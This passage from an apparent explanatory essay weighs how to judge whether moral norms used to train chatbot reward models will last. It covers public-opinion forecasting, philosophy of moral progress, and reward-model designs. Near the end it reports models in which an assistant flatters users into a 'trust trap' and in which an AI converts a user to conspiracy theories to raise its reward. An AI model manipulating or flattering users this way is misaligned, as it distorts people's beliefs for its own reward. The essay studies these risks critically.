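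Returning annotators should answer at least three times because, as Kiley and Vaisey point out, researchers can't tell a lasting change from a passing one with only two answers. But keeping people in a study is difficult. Of the 1,227 participants who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks, only 132 (about 11 per cent) completed all five sessions, even though the study lasted no more than two weeks. If people who are changing their views are more likely to drop out, the norm will look more stable than it is.

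A developer can partly compensate by recruiting a fresh random sample at each date alongside the returning group. With 1,000 people in each sample, a fall in support from 97 to 95 per cent would be about 2.3 times the standard error, which the developer would have a reasonable chance of detecting. Storing dates and years of birth costs almost nothing, but a developer who doesn't record them at the start may be unable to recover them after the annotators have left.

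## What the reasons behind a norm add

A developer who starts recording dates and birth years today will wait years for a trend, but can collect people's reasons immediately. If two norms each have 95 per cent support, and people defend one by saying it prevents harm and the other by saying it has always been the rule, the first seems more likely to last. Researchers have tested versions of this guess with some success on questions that already divide people, but there is much less evidence on questions where people agree.

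### Which side has the better arguments

The most thoroughly tested version is *moral argument theory*, which Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed in 2015. According to the theory, nearly everyone considers harm, unfair treatment and loss of freedom relevant to moral questions, but appeals to authority, loyalty or purity persuade mainly conservatives. An opinion has an *argument advantage* if it is easier to defend than its opposite using the widely accepted kinds of argument. The theory predicts that such an opinion will gain support, and gain it faster the larger its advantage.

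Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives are each evenly split on some question. In the first year, 20 people on each side of each group hear an argument for the other side. Conservatives are equally open to both opinions, so 10 of them switch each way. Liberals are more open to one of the opinions, so 10 switch to it and only 5 switch away. That opinion now has 105 supporters out of 200, so the following year everyone hears arguments for it slightly more often, and conservatives start to shift towards it too.

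Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, measure the advantage by asking participants a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. Participants then tick, from a list of general arguments, those that justify their own answer, followed by those they would expect from someone who gave the opposite answer. If 60 per cent tick "someone is denied his or her rights" for one side and 10 per cent for the other, that argument contributes 0.5. The score is the average over all the widely accepted arguments and runs from −1 to 1.

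Supporters and opponents of an opinion give it almost the same score, as do men and women, and young and old people. So annotators who don't resemble the public may still give a good estimate of which arguments people associate with each side, even though they give a poor estimate of how many people accept a norm.

The group's first large test, published in 2019, compared these scores with 44 years of answers to the General Social Survey. It covered 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. Opinions with stronger support from arguments about harm and fairness gained ground faster among both liberals and conservatives. Opinion moved quickly on same-sex marriage, which people defend with arguments about fairness and oppose with arguments about authority and purity. It moved more slowly on euthanasia and a ban on pornography,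 which have powerful arguments on both sides.

A test of past trends may be partly circular, because the researchers measured the arguments after most of the change had happened. Americans may now associate fairness with same-sex marriage partly because its supporters won. If someone had run the same survey about interracial marriage in 1958, many participants would probably have chosen an argument about harm to the couple's children.

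Forecasts are a better test. Strimling and colleagues first used data up to 2010, 2012, 2014 or 2016 to predict the answers to 63 survey questions in 2018. One method used only the share of people who already held each opinion and assumed it would not change. Another extended each opinion's past trend, and a third calculated the trend from the argument advantage. The team then registered predictions for the next survey before its results came out. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

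| Forecast | No change | Past trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 2012 to 2018 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 2014 to 2018 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2018 to 2021, all 60 questions | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 2018 to 2021, without 14 questions tied to political events | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Over eight years, knowing the arguments cut the typical error by a third compared with knowing only the level of support. But the scores behind the first four rows were produced after most of the change had happened. In the one forecast made in advance, argument advantage did slightly better than assuming no change and no better than extending the trend. It got the direction right on 68 per cent of the questions, against 60 per cent for the trend.

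Leaving out the 14 questions on subjects such as police violence and free speech for people who advocate a military coup raises those figures to 76 and 61 per cent. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol shifted opinion on these subjects. Their explanation is plausible, but they decided to leave the questions out after seeing the results. The pandemic had also moved the survey online and cut its response rate from 60 to 17 per cent, so some of the apparent change may reflect who answered.

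The method does not need a norm to have a history, which matters for norms about chatbots because hardly any have one. About 100 people per question were enough for 27 questions that the group had not scored before.

### Other countries, and where the theory fails

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. They measured argument advantage in the United States and Greece and got almost identical scores. Opinions with a larger advantage tended to gain more support. The correlation was 0.87 across ten issues in one international survey and 0.54 across fifteen in another. Across all 33 issues it was 0.63, which means the scores account for about 40 per cent of the differences in how opinions moved. Change was also faster in societies where people rely more on harm and fairness than on authority,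 loyalty and purity.

In one clear failure, support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell, even though arguments from harm, fairness and liberty strongly favour equal rights, with a score of 0.47. The researchers suggest that growing migration raised practical worries that moral arguments don't capture.

Their full results include other failed predictions. The table below sorts all 33 issues by the size of the argument advantage, in either direction, and shows how many moved as the theory predicts.

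| Size of argument advantage | Issues | Moved as predicted | Moved the other way | No measured advantage or no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or more | 16 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Under 0.3 | 17 | 6 | 9 | 2 |

The cut-off of 0.3 is arbitrary, and some issues overlap, since homosexuality and abortion each appear more than once. Even so, it seems a developer could learn something from a large advantage but very little from a small one.

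One of the wrong predictions concerns a norm much like the one about hitting dogs. The view that parents can be justified in beating their children scored −0.28, because the widely accepted arguments count against it, but acceptance rose slightly in the 35 countries with data. So a strong argument that a practice is harmful doesn't guarantee that more people will come to condemn it.

Most of the 33 issues already divided people, so the study is weak evidence about near-unanimous norms, but its measure of change helps explain why such norms seem to last. Strimling and colleagues use the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of supporters to opponents. Support for the view that homosexual relations are wrong fell by 0.5 per decade on this scale, one of the fastest rates in the study. At that rate, support for a norm would fall from 60 to 25 per cent in thirty years, but support that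 started at 95 per cent would fall only to 81 per cent.

Opinion in a single country can change much faster than the international average. In the United States, 94 per cent of people disapproved of interracial marriage and 4 per cent approved in 1958. By 1997, 27 per cent disapproved and 64 per cent approved, a fall in the log-odds of disapproval of about 1.0 per decade. A near-unanimous norm with a poor argument advantage may therefore look safe for decades at the average rate of change but collapse sooner in one country.

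It is also uncertain whether arguments cause the change. The 2025 study acknowledges that experiments on how liberals and conservatives respond to different arguments have had mixed results. It cites one experiment in support of the theory, in which Jansson and Strimling gave 375 people arguments on nine issues (*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, 2025). But Luttrell and Togans point to research in which people who saw an attitude as moral were less likely to yield to a group or a persuasive message. These findings can both be true, because the theory only needs people to change their minds occasionally. It also needs them to keep discussing the question, as Strimling stressed to *Nautilus*, and many norms about chatbots may never get that much public discussion. Strimling and his co-workers ran all the tests described here, so an independent replication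 would be valuable.

### Would it be wrong if the rules allowed it?

Argument advantage is a property of an issue, and people on both sides can agree about it. Another approach is to ask how people hold a norm, in particular whether they think its force depends on someone having established it. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his followers developed the *moral-conventional test* for this in the 1970s. A researcher describes an act, such as a child pulling another's hair or talking in class without permission, and asks how serious it is. The researcher then asks whether it would be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it is wrong in other places and times, and why.

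In the early studies, the answers formed two clusters. People judged pulling hair to be serious and wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher said, and they explained this by harm, justice or rights. They thought talking in class was less serious, and acceptable if it was permitted or the local custom was different. Researchers found this pattern in many countries and in children as young as three and a half.

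Suppose people could tell whether any norm is moral by asking whether breaking it would still be wrong if the rules allowed it. If annotators unanimously called a chatbot's list of ways to hit a pet unsafe, the developer could ask them whether the list would be acceptable if company policy allowed it. If they said no, the norm would be moral, and a change of policy shouldn't affect the label. If they said yes, the label would record a company rule and should be dropped if the rule is.

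Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, argue that the features in each bundle don't always occur together. They noticed that nearly all the harmful acts in earlier studies were things children do in a schoolyard, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers, so they asked 1,635 people online about a wider range of harmful acts. Each participant judged an act twice, for example first when an authority forbade it and then when the authority allowed it. The table shows how many said the act was not OK.

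| Act | Not OK when forbidden | Not OK when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher spanks a disruptive pupil | 95% | 56% |
| Sergeant physically abuses trainees in a mock interrogation | 91% | 42% |
| Officer whips a sailor | 94% | 78% |
| Abuse of a prisoner | 99% | 85% |
| Pulling hair | 96% | 86% |
| Hitting | 86% | 48% |

With the ban in place, at least 91 per cent condemned each of the first five acts, and a small panel of annotators would often have been unanimous on each. Without the ban, only about half condemned spanking or the abuse of trainees, while most still condemned the abuse of prisoners. This is the study's most useful result for developers because it shows that a norm can owe much of its near-universal support to a rule that could be repealed, and that asking about the same act without the rule can reveal this.

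Kelly and colleagues also found that people don't always judge past actions by norms against harm. Many participants thought it acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. Even in the case of slavery, 11 per cent of participants called the practice OK in ancient Greece and Rome, compared with 7 per cent for the American South.

People can also treat norms as universal when no one obviously gets hurt. Kelly and colleagues review a study in which children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave most of the "moral" responses to mixed-sex bathing and to calling a teacher by his first name. Such people may see a harm that the researcher doesn't. Royzman (2011) describes earlier experiments in which perceived harm, broadly understood, best predicted whether participants moralised spitting at the dinner table and incest between siblings. If so, a norm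 about a seemingly harmless act may depend on a factual belief that could change.

The permission question has a flaw, because an order changes the act as well as the rule. A teacher who spanks a child after her principal has clearly told her not to is both hurting the child and disobeying the principal, and some participants may have condemned the disobedience. Trainees who join a programme that openly includes rough treatment have arguably consented to it. Which version participants saw first also affected most of the results. Other psychologists criticised the study's argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*.

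A norm can have one of these markers without the others, so a developer shouldn't infer one from another. The developer could instead ask annotators separately whether a response would still be unsafe if the company allowed it, if the law allowed it, and in a country with different customs. Each reply shows whether the norm might survive that change. Even if annotators say yes to every question, the norm may not last, because they are reporting what they think now about an imaginary case.

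### Appiah's three signs

*What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, a 2010 essay by the philosopher Appiah, lists three signs that later generations will condemn a practice: people have already heard the arguments against it; its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral arguments; and its supporters avoid learning facts that would make them uncomfortable.

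Slavery in the Americas is his main example. The case against it had been known for centuries. Defenders asked how anyone could grow cotton without slaves, and people who ate the sugar or wore the cotton didn't think about how it was produced. Abolitionists therefore published drawings of the inside of slave ships.

Drinking alcohol is a good comparison because the norm that permits it survived a serious challenge. By 1919 Americans had heard the case against drink for generations. Defenders of drinking could point to custom, jobs and tax revenue, and could argue that human nature wouldn't change. Drinkers no doubt preferred not to think about families that alcohol had ruined. A careful observer could have found all three signs. The United States banned the sale of alcohol the following year, but it repealed the ban in 1933, and most Americans today don't condemn moderate drinking. Appiah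 names Prohibition as a movement that came to seem "quaint or misguided", and concedes that it can be hard to tell such movements from abolition at the time.

Hindsight also makes the signs seem to fit slavery better than they did at the time. Its defenders had moral and religious arguments as well as practical ones. Aristotle wrote of "justly acquiring" slaves, and the Bible included rules on how severely owners could beat them. Someone who knows that slavery was later rejected will readily dismiss these as mere tradition, but a person living at the time might have counted them as moral arguments and concluded that the second sign was missing.

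Appiah looked at past practices that people now condemn, so his method can't show how often the signs appear in practices that nobody came to condemn. Suppose people eventually condemn 20 out of 100 disputed practices. If the signs are present in 18 of those and in 40 of the other 80, only 18 of the 58 practices with the signs, or 31 per cent, will be condemned. To get the real numbers, a researcher could collect debates from 1900, remove anything that reveals the outcomes, and ask people who don't know the outcomes to look for the signs.

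Appiah named four practices that he expected to be condemned, and these forecasts can be checked over time. The blog Afflictor reproduces his passage on American prisons, written when the United States had 4 per cent of the world's population and a quarter of its prisoners. He thought all three signs were present. But he didn't say when the condemnation would come, and since arguments against slavery circulated for centuries before abolition, it is hard to say when his forecast would count as wrong.

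The end of duelling suggests another difficulty with predicting a norm's future from people's reasons. In 1804, when Vice President Aaron Burr killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over disparaging remarks, gentlemen fought to protect their honour. In an interview for The Kojo Nnamdi Show's *Honor and Moral Revolutions* (2010), Appiah explained that duelling ended when it began to make men look ridiculous. They still cared about honour, but it was now a reason not to fight. A survey of reasons would have recorded "honour" before and after, and missed the change in what people thought honourable.

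### Whether a norm survives reflection

People's first reasons for a norm may not be their best ones, so a developer could also ask whether they would keep the norm after thinking it through. John Rawls called the end point of that process *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and she continues until her judgements and principles fit together.

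Someone might judge that it is wrong to hit a dog during training, and explain this by the principle that people shouldn't cause animals pain for their own convenience. The principle also seems to condemn much of modern pig farming, which she supports. She can stop supporting it, or narrow the principle, perhaps to animals that people have taken into their homes. Either way, she keeps the norm about dogs. If she gave up the principle altogether because she is sure that farming is acceptable, she would need a new reason for the norm or might lose it.

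A norm that many people keep after this kind of scrutiny has survived some of the arguments that could later undermine it. But people who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria, and nobody can consider arguments that don't exist yet. Well-read people in a society that accepted slavery could have reached an equilibrium that included it.

*Deliberative polls*, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, bring some of this process into a survey. Organisers question a random sample of the public, then invite them to spend a day or more together. The participants read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups with a moderator, and question experts on opposing sides. At the end they answer the original questions again. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas held eight such polls of their customers. On average, the share willing to pay more for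 renewable energy rose from 52 per cent before the discussions to 84 per cent afterwards.

An ordinary survey in Texas would have found an almost even split on a question that most people answered the same way after discussing it. Support for a norm could also fall sharply from 97 per cent once people have heard the case against it. A deliberative poll would reveal that weakness, but it couldn't show that the wider public will come to the same view, because most people will never spend a weekend on the question and participants may return to their old views at home.

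Everyday discussion seems to have less uniform effects. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) compared Americans who often discuss politics with those who seldom do, using 81 issues from the General Social Survey and 27 from a survey about elections. Frequent discussion was associated with more liberal opinions among liberals, but there was little difference among conservatives. The comparison can't show that discussion changed anyone's mind, since people with firm opinions may talk more. But it suggests that how discussion affects support for a norm depends on who takes part, so a developer's deliberative panel should include conservatives as well as liberals.

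### What lasting agreement would prove

Philosophers disagree about whether a norm must be correct if it has a large argument advantage, doesn't depend on anyone's permission, survives reflection and spreads from country to country.

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) treats long-run agreement as evidence of moral truth. He is a *moral realist*, someone who believes that some moral claims are objectively true and that people can know them. He argues that societies have been moving towards liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. The murder rate in Europe has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Slavery, once accepted in many societies, is now illegal in every country. Most of the world has abolished judicial torture, and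 women have gained the vote.

Huemer then asks what could explain so many changes in the same direction. Biological evolution is far too slow. Saying that culture changed doesn't explain why it changed in that direction, and a separate local cause for each reform would require a series of coincidences. If liberal values are objectively correct, and people slowly come to recognise this, we should expect a common trend. He doesn't claim that moral knowledge is easy to acquire or that most moral beliefs amount to knowledge.

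Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, accepts the trend toward liberal values but rejects the assumption that values would diverge if there were no moral truth to discover. Most people don't want their rulers to abuse them, and they push for better treatment whenever they have the power. As societies grow richer and less violent, people also find it easier to empathise with strangers. Self-interest and empathy would therefore move many societies in a liberal direction whether or not liberalism is true. Cofnas concludes that the trend can't support moral realism, but doesn't claim that this refutes it.

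Other critics put more weight on circumstances. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) argues that the historical record fits *antirealism*, the denial of objective moral knowledge, better than it fits Huemer's view. As Cofnas summarises Hopster, societies that trade with one another and live through the same wars come to share an outlook, which is liberal partly by accident. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think that people extend moral concern to outsiders when outsiders no longer seem dangerous. Cofnas replies that this can't explain better treatment of women, whom men never saw as a dangerous outside group. His own appeal to self-interest similarly doesn't explain why concern for animals has grown, since animals can't campaign for themselves.

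The Overcoming Bias post *Testing Moral Progress* questions whether there has been any convergence at all. Convergence means that opinions have become less varied, and values could change a lot without that happening. The post also argues that rising wealth explains the changes in values better than the gradual discovery of moral truth.

A realist can accept much of this and reply that the causes of a belief don't always discredit it. When enslaved people resisted, they were acting in their own interest, but they also forced others to notice how much they suffered. And if morality consists of rules that serve everyone's interests in the long run, people who pursue those interests may be finding out what is right. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* explains that people's views can converge for reasons unrelated to good reasoning, so a realist who replies this way needs separate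 evidence that they converged for the right reasons.

Moral argument theory does not provide that evidence. It ties change to arguments about harm and fairness, but only on the grounds that these arguments persuade more people. Huemer could explain this by saying that they are good arguments, and Cofnas by saying that they work on an empathy that natural selection produced for other purposes. Both explanations predict the same survey results.

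The two accounts sometimes predict different futures. If people are discovering moral truths, liberal norms should have some tendency to recover after a setback, much as knowledge does. If the norms depend on safety and prosperity, a long war or depression could reverse them, and they might not recover. The fall in support for immigrants' rights fits the second account a little better, though one issue over a few decades proves little. A developer who assumes the trend will continue is therefore also assuming something about its cause.

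A forecast of which norms will last doesn't show which norms people ought to accept. A norm can last because the people or animals it harms have no power to object, and a good norm can lose support in a frightened country. If a developer became confident that most people would approve of hitting dogs by 2056, the developer would have reason to expect new annotators to label answers about it differently, but the forecast would not justify training the chatbot to recommend it.

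## Reward models when norms change

Suppose a developer's evidence about hitting dogs is as good as it could be. Nearly everyone rejects it, the young as firmly as the old, opinion hasn't moved in decades, and most people would still object if the rules allowed it. Under Step 5, the developer would treat the norm as fixed, so the reward model would penalise answers that recommend hitting dogs and no later label could change this.

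A reward model that favours norms its developer expects to last may, over enough time, help make that forecast come true. If people in 2056 still think hitting dogs is wrong, they may have kept the norm for their own reasons, or partly because chatbots repeated it for thirty years. *Value lock-in* occurs when values persist because a system or institution holds them in place, whether or not people would otherwise have kept them. Past trends in opinion are little help in predicting lock-in, since nearly all of them come from before people asked chatbots for advice.

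Chatbots can change what people think. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, with effects that lasted at least two months. In another, people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. Neither result shows that a chatbot can stop the views of a whole population from changing.

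### How an assistant could slow a change in values

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, use a mathematical model to study a society in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values. The model tracks a user's values (V), the assistant's picture of those values (M) and the environment (E), which stands for the values that would serve the user best in current social conditions. For a single user, it has two equations:

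rate of change of V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

rate of change of M = λ × (V − M)

Experience pulls the user's values, V, towards the environment at a rate w. Conversations with the assistant pull V towards M, the assistant's model of those values, at a rate α, which measures the assistant's influence. The assistant keeps learning about the user, so M follows V at a rate λ. But M reflects the user's earlier values, so the assistant's influence pulls the user back towards them.

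Now suppose the environment moves steadily in one direction. The user and the assistant eventually move at the same speed, each some distance behind. The assistant trails the user by 1/λ steps of drift, because only at that distance does it learn fast enough to keep up. The user has to make up for both the drift and the assistant's backward pull, which gives

user's lag = (1 + α/λ) / w

With the researchers' default parameters (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the user trails the environment by 40 steps of drift, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. The assistant trails it by 50. The formula gives these lags for other values, with w kept at 0.05:

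| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | User's lag | Assistant's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 130 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 220 | 320 |

An influential assistant does little harm if it learns quickly, but a moderately influential one that learns slowly still causes a long lag. A reward model that treats a norm as fixed is the extreme case because its learning rate on that norm is zero. With the default α and w, the user's values would then change at only a third of the environment's speed (0.05 / 0.15) and keep falling further behind.

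People would presumably stop using such an outdated assistant if they noticed the problem. If the assistant keeps learning, though, they may see no problem. In the model, people decide whether to use the assistant by how well it matches their own values, and its distance from the user is always 1/λ steps, however strong its influence. At the default speed of 0.002 per step, the probability of use is 99.8 per cent under the researchers' formula, even though user and assistant are both far behind the environment. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. Flattery makes it worse, because a flattering assistant appears to share the user's values more closely than it does.

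Slow drift does little damage in this model. At the default speed, a user who is 40 steps behind is at a distance of 0.08 and has a utility of 0.987 by the model's formula, compared with 0.997 for a user 20 steps behind. Sudden changes matter more. When the researchers moved the environment by 1.5 units at once, a population with an influence of 0.1 recovered quickly, but one with an influence of 0.5 stayed far behind and kept using its assistants. By the two equations alone, the remaining distance eventually halves every 32 steps in the first population and every 89 in the second, compared with every 14 with no influence. The equations therefore describe a long delay rather than permanent lock-in, provided that the assistant keeps learning and the environment stays put.

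The delay can spread to institutions. In one extension, laws and customs respond to what people currently value as well as to outside forces such as technology. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05 and the other parameters keep their defaults, change slows to half the speed of the outside forces when assistants have no influence, and to a third when they do.

Whether the lag is harmful depends on what E represents. The model assumes that there is a best set of values for current conditions and scores users by their distance from it, so part of the harm of lagging follows from that assumption. If E represented the demands of a government stripping a minority of its rights, the equations would produce the same lag, but most of us would consider it protective. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that strong anchoring might guard against such harmful shifts. They also simulate the same people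 throughout, which leaves out cohort replacement, and they chose the value of α without measuring any real assistant's influence. The model explains how a fixed norm could slow a change in opinion, but we can't use it to estimate by how much.

### Are chatbots already narrowing opinion?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes a more worrying outcome, in which people and chatbots repeat one another's beliefs until a whole population is confident of something false. The mechanism is double counting. Someone tells a chatbot her opinion, and its developer trains the next version on opinions like hers. The new version repeats the opinion to her, and she becomes more confident because she takes this as independent confirmation. Her greater confidence then goes into the next round of training.

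In their mathematical model, a chatbot gives each user's belief a weight a, and each user gives the chatbot's belief a weight b, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Beliefs converge on the truth as long as

number of users × a × b ≤ 1

and on something false above that. With 100 users, a and b need only exceed 0.1 each, which Qiu and colleagues consider a weak condition. It looks less weak if the chatbot treats its users as a group. Suppose it gives the opinions of all 100 together no more weight than one person's, so that a is 0.01. Lock-in then requires b to exceed 1, which means that people trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people do tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

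How much people trust a chatbot is therefore crucial, and they don't seem to adjust their trust very well. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 128 psychology students first encountered an assistant that was helpful, mixed or unhelpful on questions they had felt sure about, then heard its arguments on questions they were unsure about. When the students got no feedback on the right answers, the assistant was highly persuasive on the later questions whatever its earlier record, and as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. People rarely get such feedback on moral questions, so they may find it even harder to learn when a chatbot's moral advice is unreliable.

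Qiu and colleagues also simulated the feedback loop with 100 agents and an authority, all run on the same small language model. The agents started with varied opinions on a topic from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarised everyone's opinions, and the agents updated their own after consulting it. On all four topics, the agents converged near one extreme or the other. Convergence is unsurprising when all the agents consult the same source and have instructions about how far to trust it. The move to the extremes is more interesting, but it may be a quirk of the language model.

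The researchers looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They measured how varied the concepts related to morality, politics or religion were in users' messages over about a year. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards all three times the site switched to a newer version of a model.

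The result was less clear when the researchers followed individual heavy users and allowed for other differences. Variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant, and the drop on the main measure was not (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. People's messages are also an indirect guide to their beliefs, because someone who settles into using a chatbot for one kind of task will mention fewer concepts even if her beliefs haven't changed.

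Other experiments have had mixed results. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises one in which interacting with AI amplified small biases in people's judgement. In another, groups made up only of AI systems lost variety as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance between creativity and variety. A third found preliminary signs that mixed groups end up less polarised, which could be good news or an early sign of the convergence that Qiu and colleagues fear.

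Personalised chatbots might preserve more variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates writers who adapt to a language model that also learns from them. In the long run, variety was lowest when everyone shared one model and highest when each writer's model gave extra weight to that writer. But if every assistant steers its user towards the opinions they held last year, people will find it harder to change their minds, even though they still disagree with one another.

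The lock-in hypothesis therefore has a plausible mechanism, but the evidence from real use is weak. None of these studies measured whether a chatbot prolonged a norm that nearly everyone accepted.

### Giving older labels less weight

One way to keep a reward model from falling behind is to date the labels and let the old ones count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this by adding a single factor to the usual loss. If T is the present and a label dates from time t, the label contributes

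γ^(T − t − 1) × ln(1 + exp(−gap))

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 and the gap is the same difference in rewards as before. With γ at 0.95, a label from the latest period has a weight of 1 and one from twenty periods earlier has a weight of about 0.36. With γ at 1, every label counts equally and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Son and colleagues apply it to direct preference optimisation, but the same weighting works for a reward model.

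Suppose labels about a norm arrive at an even rate over 100 periods, and everybody switches to the opposite view for the last 20. Only 20 per cent of the labels reflect the new view, so ordinary training, which weights all labels equally, would teach the model the old one. If each label's weight is instead multiplied by γ = 0.95 for every period of its age, the new labels have about 65 per cent of the total weight, and the model learns the new view.

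The researchers tested their method on three kinds of simulated change. In one, they took answers to a survey on global issues and gradually blended American opinion into that of Germany, Japan or Brazil. By the end of the shift, models trained with discounting predicted the current preference more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for ordinary training. In another, a different reward model took over the labelling partway through. When the switch came late and affected most of the pairs, discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. It also did no worse than ordinary training when preferences hadn't changed.

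These results are encouraging, but no person changed their mind in any of the tests. In the third kind of test, where the labels shifted from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, the researchers also set γ with a formula that used the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know. The exact value may not matter much, since final accuracy in a simpler simulation was about the same for any γ between 0.5 and 0.9.

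A deeper problem with discounting by age is that it treats every recent shift as real. In the example above, a fashion that lasted only the latest 14 of 100 periods would outweigh everything people had said before. As Keswani and colleagues found with kidney patients, a shift in someone's answers may be a change of mind or just noise, and the two can't be told apart by the date of a label. Discounting also wastes evidence when a norm is stable. With γ at 0.95, 100 periods of labels give an estimate only as precise as 39 equally weighted periods would.

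Later work tries to get better information about change. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that labels collected during a conversation favour whatever wins immediate approval, and that developers should also ask people for their judgement later. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on training a puppy can judge that advice much better after six months with the dog. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers people's current preferences from a few recent examples, so that the developer needn't retrain it after every change. The method also uses how long people took to choose, because binary choices alone don't fully determine the reward. Adapting this easily is useful for matters of taste but risky for norms, because whoever supplies the examples can change which responses the model rewards.

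Even good new labels may not replace an old norm completely. Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared ten leading open reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to agency, such as achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to communion, such as friendship. The difference remained when they trained both kinds on identical preference data, and it was surprisingly durable when they varied the source and amount of the data. A developer who collects new labels about a norm should therefore test whether the reward model's scores have changed, and may have to start from a different base model if they haven't.

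### Tracking values across nine centuries

A reward model that follows opinion is always slightly behind it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, which preceded the lock-in paper, ask whether a system could learn how values change and so anticipate the next change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained a smaller and a larger language model for each century to stand in for people of the time. They then measured each model's values on 19 dimensions with about 5,000 questions.

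The project sets three tasks. In the *follow* task, an AI system receives preferences from one century after another and has to match those of the current century. In *predict*, it also scores points for resembling later centuries. In *co-evolve*, the system's answers also help train the model that simulates people, so each influences the other. The score depends on whether the simulated people end up closer to the values of later centuries.

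The researchers compared a method that retrains on the latest preferences with two that extrapolate past change, one in a straight line and one along a curve. They ran each with reinforcement learning (RL) and with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table gives the best score for each method, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Follow, RL | Follow, DPO | Predict, RL | Predict, DPO | Co-evolve, RL | Co-evolve, DPO |
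|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest preferences | 4.28 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 | 38.65 | 36.65 |
| Straight line | 6.24 | 6.95 | 27.16 | 31.33 | failed | 36.54 |
| Curve | 6.75 | 6.68 | 29.49 | 30.07 | failed | 38.96 |

Simple retraining came first in three columns and the curve in the other three. The straight line never came first, although with DPO it was often close. In the two failures, training damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. With DPO, retraining on the latest preferences brought the model closest to later centuries, so trying to predict moral change didn't reliably help, even in a test designed for that purpose.

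Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and the main reason for caution is the historical models, which they found reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. All of these models started as versions of Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so a model of the thirteenth century may contain a good deal of information from the twenty-first. Nearly all the documents are in English.

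A more basic problem with the scoring is that it rewards a system for resembling later centuries, although values can get worse as well as better. Qiu and colleagues say that they make no assumption about the direction of progress, but treating whatever came next as the target is itself an assumption. If people later abandoned a norm in a panic or under a dictatorship, a system would have to abandon it early to get a perfect score.

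### A target that the system can move

The co-evolve task raises a problem that better forecasting can't solve. A system that influences people's values can also influence the labels they later give it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with an imaginary user, Bob, whom an AI system can either show conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob hates conspiracy theories at first, so showing him one gives a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and showing him another then gives a reward of 100 each time.

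If the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, it will convert him to conspiracy theories whenever it can plan at least three steps ahead, because the total reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 is more than the zero it would earn by leaving him alone. Judging by Bob's original preferences avoids that result if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one and try to reverse any change of mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, and a developer risks it by fixing a norm based on today's labels.

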